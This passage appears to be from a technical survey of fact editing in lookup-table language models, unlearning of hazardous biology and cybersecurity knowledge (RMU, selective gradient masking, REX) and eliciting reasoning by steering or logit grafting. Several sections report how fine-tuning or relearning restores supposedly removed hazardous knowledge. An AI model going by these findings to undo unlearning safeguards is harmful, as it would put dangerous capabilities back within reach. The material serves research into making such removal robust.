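### Changing facts in the table alone

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing table entries is enough to change what a model treats as true. The test used LongCat-Flash-Lite, an open model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in a table of this kind. This table is simpler than Engram's because it has no gate. The model averages the retrieved vectors with the token's usual starting vector before the first layer.

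One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes four other phrasings of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", mainly by varying the words just before the name.
2. With all weights fixed, a search finds a single change $\delta$ to the vector at the end of the name that makes the model answer "English" in all five phrasings. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME use a similar search.
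3. The researchers list the table entries that each phrasing uses at that point, for sequences of two, three and four tokens.
4. They calculate changes to those entries that add up to roughly $\delta$ for every phrasing.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_{p}\Big\|\sum_{j \in G_p} u_j - \delta_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

where $u_j$ is the change to entry $j$, $G_p$ is the set of entries that phrasing $p$ uses, and $\delta_p$ is the change that phrasing needs. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common sequences, because many unrelated texts use them. The calculation covers a whole batch of edits at once, so it can look for a compromise when two facts need different changes to the same entry.

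Under the paper's settings, the penalties for rare sequences are 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. If "Danielle Darrieux" is two tokens long, then with one phrasing the two-token entry would receive 8% of $\delta$, the three-token entry 31% and the four-token entry 57%, so most of the edit would depend on the exact words before the name. With five phrasings that share the name but have different words before it, the two-token entry would receive 31%. A new phrasing that includes the name would receive at least that 31% of the change.

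Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using invented facts:

| Method | What it changes | New answer preferred | Same, with unseen phrasings | Unrelated facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | Experts | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning entries for the name | Table | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Same, with the four extra phrasings | Table | 99.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
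| EngramEdit | Table | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

As in the tests of ROME, an edit succeeds here if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Much of EngramEdit's success with unseen phrasings comes from the extra phrasings it uses, since ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind of entry also did well with them. MoEEdit, which changes the experts, got worse when it used them.

The last column is the most relevant to separation. Methods that changed only the entries for names barely affected unrelated facts, while MoEEdit made many of them wrong. But storing an edit in the table doesn't by itself protect other facts. When the researchers fine-tuned the table rows for every word in the prompts, the score for unrelated facts fell to 66.6%. Those rows included ones for common phrases, and different phrases could share a row.

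EngramEdit avoids editing shared rows by storing each change separately, under its exact sequence of tokens, and adding it to whatever the original table returns. This also makes the edits easy to undo. When the researchers switched off the changes for one fact at a time (fewer than five vectors on average), the model went back to favoring the old fact for 5,228 of the 5,850 successful answers. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes reversed none of them.

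The results held up with more edits. After 5,000, only 49 facts failed in their original phrasing. Of those, 48 were among the 433 facts that shared an entry with another edited fact, so most of the failures probably came from conflicting edits to the same entry.

Cai and colleagues also checked general ability after 5,000 edits, using six tasks with 100 questions each. The model kept over 96% of its average score. The largest decline was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, perhaps because an edit can affect one wording and not the other. Two of the tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, a simple kind of inference. But the researchers scored all six by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so none tests long chains of written reasoning. The edits did not change the backbone's weights, so any harm must have come through the vectors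 it received.

This is close to what the developer with an election result would want from structural separation. The text alone determines which entries the model will read, so the developer can work out in advance which prompts an edit could affect. After 2,000 edits, the model gave wrong answers to 567 of the 17,534 questions about unrelated facts that it had previously answered correctly. For 92% of those 567 questions, the model had read at least one changed entry. The researchers suggest that rounding differences between runs may explain the rest.

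### Facts that the model has to write down

The table also ties each fact to particular words. In the 2,000-edit test, 1.95% of the unseen phrasings used none of the changed entries for their fact, and these made up half of the failures on unseen phrasings. This can easily happen with a one-token name, because even the shortest sequence then includes the word before the name. A question that describes Darrieux without naming her would have the same problem.

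Multi-step questions show the limitation more clearly. In one MQuAKE case, the first edit changes Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and the second changes the United Kingdom's head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship. The first edit can take effect because the question contains "Fernando Santos", but the question doesn't mention the United Kingdom. If the model works out the country internally, the table never receives the words it needs to return the second edit.

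A chain of thought can solve this problem, because the table also responds to words the model has just written. Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases and compared EngramEdit with seven other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning of the experts was the strongest alternative overall:

| Facts in the chain | EngramEdit, direct answer | EngramEdit, chain of thought | Fine-tuning, chain of thought |
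|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Three | 2.8% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Four | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

Across all cases, EngramEdit's accuracy with a chain of thought is about 25%, compared with 8.5% for fine-tuning. The scoring is lenient, since a case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of several versions of its question. When the model has to answer directly, both methods score about 6%.

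The low scores don't show that the reasoning is damaged, because the published comparison has no score for the unedited model on the original facts. Without that score, we can't tell how many of these chains it could have completed anyway. The large gain from writing out the steps suggests that access to the edited facts is a major part of the problem. A separate table makes it easier to change a fact cleanly, but it may make the fact harder to use when the model reasons without writing out the steps.

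One way around this would be to look up entries by meaning. *Lngram* (2026) describes a table whose row numbers come from the model's hidden states instead of the words in the text. Two descriptions of the same person could then lead to the same entry if the backbone represents them similarly. But the table would be less separate from the backbone, because the backbone's weights would determine which entry the model reads. Further training could change which entry a prompt leads to, and a developer could no longer tell from the text alone which prompts an edit would affect.

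### What large models still keep in the backbone

Companies have since built such tables into much larger models. DeepSeek's report on its September model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a backbone of 552 billion weights and an Engram table of 196 billion. The table holds about a quarter of the total weights, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments. This version of the table adds four-token sequences. DeepSeek also dropped a small component that mixed retrieved vectors from nearby positions, because the gain didn't justify the complexity.

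Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in a similar table. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team reports that enlarging the table's vocabulary kept lowering the loss, while scores on other benchmarks levelled off. Storing more phrases helps the model predict text, but beyond some point it does little for the abilities those benchmarks measure.

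These backbones probably still memorise a great deal. The original Engram model could answer some factual questions with its table off, and that result may understate how much the backbone had memorised. Many facts also aren't tied to a phrase of two to four tokens. The entry for "Kharga Oasis" could help a model recall that the oasis is in Egypt, but what follows from a clause in a contract, or which of two drugs is safer for a particular patient, depends on words that may be far apart. Engram's training also doesn't force facts into the table, because storing them in the backbone can reduce the loss too.

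EngramEdit has not yet been shown to work on these larger designs. The simple sum in step 4 does not hold for tables with a gate, because changing an entry also changes how much of it the model lets in. Cai and colleagues derive a version for such tables, but they ran their experiments only on LongCat-Flash-Lite.

Developers can also fill a table without training it. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran an existing model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on three million common phrases and stored its activations as table entries. Each table took about three hours to compute on one A100 chip. They then trained a new, smaller model to read the frozen entries, with an ordinary Engram table for phrases without a frozen entry. At 2.8 billion trainable weights, the new model averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4% for ordinary Engram and 52.0% for a model without a table.

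So a model can use a store that another network produced, at least if it learns to read that store during its own training. Attaching a new table to a finished model would be much more useful for updates, but Cheng, Guan and colleagues leave that for future work. Their benchmarks mostly test common sense and reading, and none directly tests factual recall, so the gains don't show that the new model acquired the larger model's facts. In their smallest setting, ordinary Engram also scored below the model without a table, 45.0% against 45.6%, because of a nine-point drop on one yes-or-no question set.

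### No test of values

The experiments with Engram and EngramEdit did not test values. Cheng and colleagues tested base models on knowledge, reasoning, reading, code and mathematics. Cai and colleagues measured only factual recall and general ability. Their model can follow chat instructions, so they could also have measured how often it refused harmful requests before and after 5,000 edits.

Values may be stored in the table as well as the backbone, so editing entries could change them. Each entry is a vector, and training can put anything into it that helps predict the text after a phrase. The entry for a politician's name could carry a hostile tone along with the politician's party, and the entry for a chemical could help trigger a refusal. EngramEdit searches for a vector that produces the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes a phrase such as "Danielle Darrieux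 is a". That penalty might not catch a change in the model's attitude to the person. A useful test would edit neutral facts about people and substances, then check the model's tone and refusals both on prompts that use the changed entries and on prompts that don't.

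## Removing a whole domain of knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove a whole subject from a model instead of one fact. A company that publishes its model's weights might want the model to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus more dangerous. Editing facts one by one won't achieve this, because a subject contains thousands of facts, and the model also needs many of them to answer harmless questions. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge (the forget set) and keeps the rest (the retain set).

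The word covers two different aims, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 articles about photosynthesis, and the author of one article asks the developer to remove it. If the removal works perfectly, the model still understands photosynthesis, because it learned about it from the other 999. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. They keep the word "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $S$ the chosen examples and $S^{\text{full}}$ every example of the concept, the ideal results are

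$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Removing a domain means aiming for the second, a model that behaves as if it had never read about the subject.

### Scrambling activations with RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, together with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a finished model on two kinds of text. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the vector the original model produced there, RMU minimises

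$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training preserves the activations for ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with almost no information to use in an answer. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

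RMU lowered two models' accuracy on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while their average on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, changed little. But RMU also reduced harmless knowledge. It left most college biology and computer science knowledge intact, but scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which gave RMU little information about which parts of virology to protect.

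They also trained linear probes on the altered models' activations, and the probes did barely better than guessing. They took this as a sign that RMU had done more than mask the knowledge. This is weak evidence, though, because probes read activations, and RMU scrambles activations. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so anything stored in other layers is still there.

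### Hidden or erased?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard, that the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be no different from those it would have had if the founding year had been 1949, apart from random variation in training.

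Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still contains facts it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger tested this indirectly. They used facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making the model unlearn all of these facts, they retaught it some and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the rest returns, the model must still have contained them. With RMU and two other methods, models recovered at least 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from their original training. This figure applies only to unlearning mild enough to leave other knowledge largely intact.

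Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that even training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the knowledge that RMU and another method, LLMU, were meant to remove. Most of that knowledge was therefore still in the models. Both methods also noticeably harmed the models' general ability, including some knowledge they were meant to keep.

Quick relearning of a removed subject suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased, but a capable model might learn the subject quickly even if it had never encountered it. A fair test needs a second model that never learned the subject, so that researchers can compare how long each takes to learn it.

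### Leaving the subject out, or giving it its own weights

Data filtering removes documents about a subject before training starts, so that the model doesn't learn it. Finding them all is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it removes over 8% of the training data. Facts about biology also appear in articles about explorers, farming and food.

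Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn the subject in weights that they could delete afterwards. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a version of gradient routing, which controls which weights each training example can change. They designate a small part of every layer for the subject, then treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | While the model reads it | Weights it can update |
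|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the designated weights |
| Labelled as something else | The designated weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights |

The training described in the second row makes the rest of the network work without the designated weights. After training, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero.

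Biology hidden among the unlabelled texts could still update any weight. In practice, most of what the model learns from it ends up in the designated weights. A simplified MLP layer shows why. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and adds $a_j v_j$ to the layer's output, then the gradient for $v_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_j\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Suppose an unlabelled article about cell division produces an activation of 2 in a designated neuron, which has already learned from labelled biology, and 0.1 in an ordinary one. The designated neuron's update is then 20 times larger. This makes it respond more strongly to the next such article, so the process reinforces itself.

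Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Larger models leaked less, although even the largest was tiny.

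Gradient measurements support only part of the explanation. The designated weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, but the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### A Wikipedia model without biology

Their more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the researchers designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

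At any given level of general knowledge, measured by loss on topics such as culture and history, the masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model did. However, it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general loss.

The researchers then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. For comparison, they included an ordinary model whose biology knowledge they had removed with RMU.

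| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

A model never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million tokens or more to learn biology, so the RMU model, which relearned it faster, must have kept a great deal of its biology knowledge. The masked model was trained on all of those articles, yet it relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered model. This is strong evidence that its knowledge of biology was in the weights that the researchers deleted.

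These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and too weak for tests such as the WMDP questions to be informative. The results therefore measure how well a model predicts biology articles, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. We can't determine from a higher loss how much of the damage was to belief content and how much was to the ability to reason about living things.

### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

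Researchers have long suspected that unlearning causes collateral damage because the unwanted knowledge shares structure with the rest of what the model knows. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, so those changes could have introduced other differences that explained the results. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both fixed and varied the model.

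They trained six Wikipedia models of the same design as Shilov's, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that. They wanted the masking only to vary how entangled biology was with other knowledge, so they did not delete the designated weights afterwards. Masking randomly chosen steps instead would have separated the subjects substantially even at low percentages, because unlabelled biology ends up in the designated weights.

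To check the entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues ran 1,024 passages from each domain through the models, averaged the final-layer activations for each passage, and measured how far apart the resulting groups of vectors were. Separation increased with masking on all three of their measures, most sharply between 40% and 60% masking. As a control, they compared general topics with the sciences closest to biology, two groups that the masking had treated alike. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

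They then removed biology from every model with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology worse and other topics better, concentrating on the biology tokens it predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains only on other topics, while rewarding the model for moving its weights away from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the activations for biology.

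To compare the models fairly, the researchers held the amount of forgetting constant. They measured how much each model's loss on general topics had risen at the point where its biology loss had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to a perplexity about one and a half times as high.

| Unlearning method | Collateral damage, most entangled model relative to least entangled models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much |
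| RMU | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars |

In the first and clearest result, the models split into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements, and the fully entangled model had the most damage at every level of forgetting. With RMU, the damage to general topics was very small in all the models, and the 20% model broke the pattern by doing about as well as the least entangled ones. The difference under weight divergence regularisation could be noise. It may also be smaller because that method never uses biology text, so it is less able to target the weights that masking set aside.

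Performance fell more in the sciences closest to biology than on general topics. None of the methods trained on those sciences, so the training did not protect knowledge of them. Less entangled models again did better under weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation, but the results for RMU were less clear.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking changes the whole course of training and may change other properties of the model. Most obviously, masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so unlearning might do less damage because the knowledge is in one place, however entangled the activations are. The experiment can't separate this explanation from entanglement. Even so, it shows that the same unlearning method, with the same data, can do several times more damage in one model than in another.

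### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Selective gradient masking has to start at the beginning of training, which makes it useless for a model that already exists. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues published a method for finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. It works on mixture-of-experts models, where a component called the router chooses which experts process each token. The method, REX, has four main steps:

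1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and add a copy of each to the model. An expert that handles 12% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones is a better choice than one that handles 30% and 28%. The researchers added eight copies to every layer.
2. Continue training with masks, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones. Further terms in the loss teach the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts.
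3. Delete the new experts.
4. Use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, fell only from 85.8% to 83.3%. When the researchers put the new experts back, biology accuracy rose to 80.8%, so most of the knowledge was still available in the experts they had removed.

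The intermediate results for another model, Intern-S2, are less clear-cut. Deleting the new experts lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at about 79%. The new experts therefore mattered more for biology than randomly chosen original ones, but the original network could still answer most of the questions without them. The clean-up with RMU lowered the score to 29.6%, a larger drop than the deletion caused. Restoring the new experts then raised it to 61.9%. The simplest explanation is that the new experts and the original network held overlapping knowledge, much as models often have several routes to a single fact.

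Jin and colleagues also tested whether the removal lasted through ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens that excluded the life sciences:

| Model | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | REX, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

REX did much better on all three models, but it was tested differently from the other methods. The researchers put REX's new experts back before the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, which let those experts absorb hazardous knowledge as it returned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who fine-tunes the released version has no such experts to delete, so these figures don't show how well the removal would survive that fine-tuning.

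### Where dual-use knowledge overlaps

REX also damaged the subjects closest to its target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the total drop in score after REX removed hazardous biology. On Qwen3.5, where the overall score fell by 5.2 points, this implies a fall of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects and no more than three in the others.

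Such losses are hard to avoid when knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmless and dangerous purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons. First, defensive and offensive work use the same technical vocabulary, and a request to check whether a software patch works may differ from a request to exploit the flaw only in the user's final goal. Second, a model's early and middle layers build general concepts that both kinds of work need, and the two diverge mainly in later layers. Third, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

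Ronchetti's remedy resembles the projection in AlphaEdit, but it protects harmless questions in the same field instead of general facts. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the activation strength on those questions, then removes them from any change to the weights. In the layers it edits, these directions take up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

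The models kept their harmless knowledge, with accuracy of at least 99.6% on the matched questions. The method removed hazardous knowledge less reliably. One version reduced Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but reduced Gemma-3-4B's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Another version lowered Gemma's accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. Perhaps much of what Gemma uses to answer them lies in the directions that the method protects. The compliance rates are also weak evidence about knowledge, since a model can refuse a request even if it still has the knowledge to fulfil it.

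### Does skill outlast the facts?

A model might keep its skill in a domain after losing the domain's facts, just as someone who forgot every date in European history might still be able to judge whether a source was reliable. The standard benchmark, WMDP, can't measure this because it tests facts and skill together. Deeb and Roger had to filter its questions for their own tests, partly because some of them test skills, and Li and colleagues designed many of the cybersecurity questions to require reasoning about code.

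A better test would be to give the model the missing facts in its prompt. If it can then solve problems in the domain, it has lost belief content but kept the skill. Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models to be able to use information in the prompt, as earlier research found for models trained on filtered data. This ability is a weakness for safety, but it is also evidence that a model can reason about a subject it barely studied. RMU would probably give a different result. It scrambles the activations for any text that resembles the forget set, so it should also interfere with reading a relevant passage.

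Some of a model's skills come from the data being removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to remove them. The model might stop reproducing the solutions but still be better at new problems because it trained on them. Yoon and colleagues argue that true unlearning should also remove that improvement if a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. By this standard, a skill that remains after the facts behind it are gone could be a sign that the unlearning failed.

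Facts that seem to be gone can also remain available for inference. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods with questions that use a removed fact indirectly. For example, after removing the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they would ask on which continent he held citizenship. One method, tested on Llama-3.1-8B, removed 63.5% of the original accuracy on chained questions like this, but only 27.6% on questions that require working backwards from a false consequence. Some indirect questions are easier because they need less detail. A model with only a vague memory of Louis Joseph could still guess "Europe". But the large differences between types of question also fit the evidence that models use different weights for the same fact in different tasks. This may explain both why a model can still use a removed fact in inferences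 and why editing a fact often doesn't change the inferences that depend on it.

Qian and colleagues also measured general reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU preserved 99.2% of the original score but removed little of the target knowledge. Another method, PALU, removed 93.0% of that knowledge but preserved only 49.9% of the reasoning score. This drop suggests that facts and reasoning are entangled, but it could also be a side effect of how PALU works, since making the model less certain of its next token could disrupt any written answer.

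The same problem affects an extreme result in Jin and colleagues' comparison. When they removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5 with a method called gradient difference, its GSM8K score dropped from 85.8% to zero, while its MMLU score only fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. GSM8K requires a written solution and MMLU requires only a choice between options, so a model that can no longer write coherently would produce the same scores. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model lost its mathematical reasoning and kept its knowledge, which would be the reverse of what happened with REX.

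Using REX to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 also lowered its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 71.4% to 53.6%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the version without the new experts scored 69.9%. If quick recovery is a sign that unlearned facts were only suppressed, the same should be true of mathematical ability, so REX probably disrupted that ability without erasing it.

### Two subjects are not knowledge and reasoning

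Selective gradient masking sorts training text by topic, so it can separate biology from history without separating knowledge from reasoning. A text on any topic contains both facts and inferences. For example, an article on genetics might explain that two pea plants, each with one copy of a recessive gene for white flowers, will produce white-flowered offspring a quarter of the time. Working this out requires a fact about recessive genes and a calculation, ½ × ½. The weights designated for biology can learn both from this article. The model will probably still be able to do the calculation after those weights are deleted, but only because it also learns it from articles about dice and insurance.

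Reasoning that occurs only in biology has no such backup. If the model learned to read evolutionary trees entirely from biology articles, deleting the designated weights would remove that skill along with the names of the species. Successful removal of a domain therefore shows that general reasoning doesn't depend on that domain's weights, but not whether the domain's facts could be removed without also removing the reasoning specific to it.

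Wybitul's experiment is still relevant because it shows that entanglement depends partly on how a model was trained. Wybitul and colleagues suggest using the same approach to test other claims about structure inside networks. To test whether knowledge and reasoning can be separated, one could label text by what it teaches instead of its topic. Plain lists of facts would update one set of weights, and logic exercises about invented objects would update another. Most ordinary text contains both facts and reasoning, so it would have to remain unlabelled. The experiment would depend on whether facts and inferences are learned in different weights as readily as Spanish and English are, even when they occur in the same sentence.

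## Improving reasoning without adding much knowledge

Researchers use pruning and unlearning to remove knowledge from a model, then check whether its reasoning survives. If knowledge and reasoning are separate, it should also be possible to improve a model's reasoning while barely changing the facts it stores. Companies appear to do this whenever they turn a base model into a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

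The improvement could come from new reasoning ability built during post-training, or from elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has but does not show by default. Elicitation may only need to change when the model uses its existing mechanisms. That could leave the weights that store facts nearly untouched, whereas post-training would have to fit new mechanisms in among those weights.

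### Steering a base model at the right moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason like reasoning models without changing any weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect about 430,000 sentences from chains of thought and sort them into a small number of groups, using the reasoning model's activations. The groups correspond to moves such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.
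2. For each group, search for a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence. An extra vector captures the general style of a chain of thought, such as its use of the first person.
3. Let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model reads along. The reasoning model's activations show which move should come next, and the matching vector goes into the base model.
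4. Try the vector at several strengths and keep the token that the reasoning model finds most likely.

They measured success by the share of the gap between the two models that steering closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{steered}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

These are some of their October 2025 results on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. The distilled models learned by imitating the written reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was trained mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

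| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The 91% is the best case, and steering changed only 12% of the tokens there. With the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, steering recovered much less of the gap to the distilled model. Distilled models may learn things from their teacher that their base models never had, which would explain the difference and mean that elicitation accounts for less of their improvement. But on GSM8K the order was reversed, and steering recovered 82% of the gap to the distilled model and 58% of the gap to QwQ-32B. Those gaps were only about two and four points, so these percentages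 are less reliable.

Timing accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement, although the paper's title credits reasoning models with learning *when* to use each move. With QwQ-32B, the general style vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Adding the specific vectors at random gave 77.8%, so choosing the right move at the right moment was worth about seven points.

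The reasoning model times the steering and, in the last step, also chooses among candidate tokens, so some of its own skill may enter the solution through these choices. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors hold far too little information to supply answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors, but the token choices add information at every steered position.

The base model's weights stayed fixed, so it cannot have stored new facts. The tests covered only mathematics, so they did not measure whether steering changed how well the model recalled facts it already had.

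### Grafting a small model's training onto a larger one

Another way to leave a model's weights alone is to change its scores for the next token, called logits. *Logit Grafting*, an ICML 2026 paper, takes a small model before and after post-training, computes how the training changed its logits, and adds that difference to a larger base model:

$$z_{\text{grafted}} = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,\big(z_{\text{small, after}} - z_{\text{small, before}}\big)$$

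The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the grafting. For any two tokens, post-training changes the small model's odds between them by some factor. Grafting raises that factor to the power $\alpha$ and multiplies the large model's odds by the result.

Suppose the next word is either "Wait", which starts a check, or "So", which continues the reasoning. Post-training raised the small model's probability of "Wait" from 10% to 40%, which multiplies its odds by six. If the large model gives "Wait" a probability of 20%, grafting with $\alpha = 1$ raises this to 60%. If the large model gives "Wait" only 0.1%, grafting raises it to 0.6%. Grafting therefore mostly matters where the large model did not already give one word nearly all the probability.

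The experiments fit this. Grafting changed between 4% and 13% of the generated tokens, mainly at positions where many continuations were plausible. When the researchers grafted the difference from a 1.5-billion-weight model onto a 7-billion-weight base model from the same family, this closed 84 to 92% of the gap between the base model and the fully post-trained 7B model on mathematics benchmarks. Grafting also worked between families, where a difference from a small Qwen model raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15% after being translated between the two vocabularies.

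In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues use a similar calculation to let a small reasoning model guide a much larger model that has had no reasoning training. They report that further training of the small model improves the results.

A 1.5B model is unlikely to pass on many facts that a 7B model lacks, so these gains probably come from the larger model using knowledge it already had. The small share of changed tokens is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a single "Wait" can send the rest of a solution in another direction. Every later token then counts as unchanged, even though the base model alone would never have reached it.

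The graft does not isolate reasoning either, because the logit difference contains everything learned in post-training, including how to behave as an assistant. The paper reports that the grafted model did better than the small donor on most alignment and truthfulness evaluations. A developer who wanted only the better mathematics would have no obvious way to leave out the rest.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

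In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

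$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Training has raised its average pass@1 from 2% to 45%, which looks like a large gain in ability, but lowered its average pass@256 from 99% to 50%, since the base model would almost certainly have solved both problems in 256 tries.

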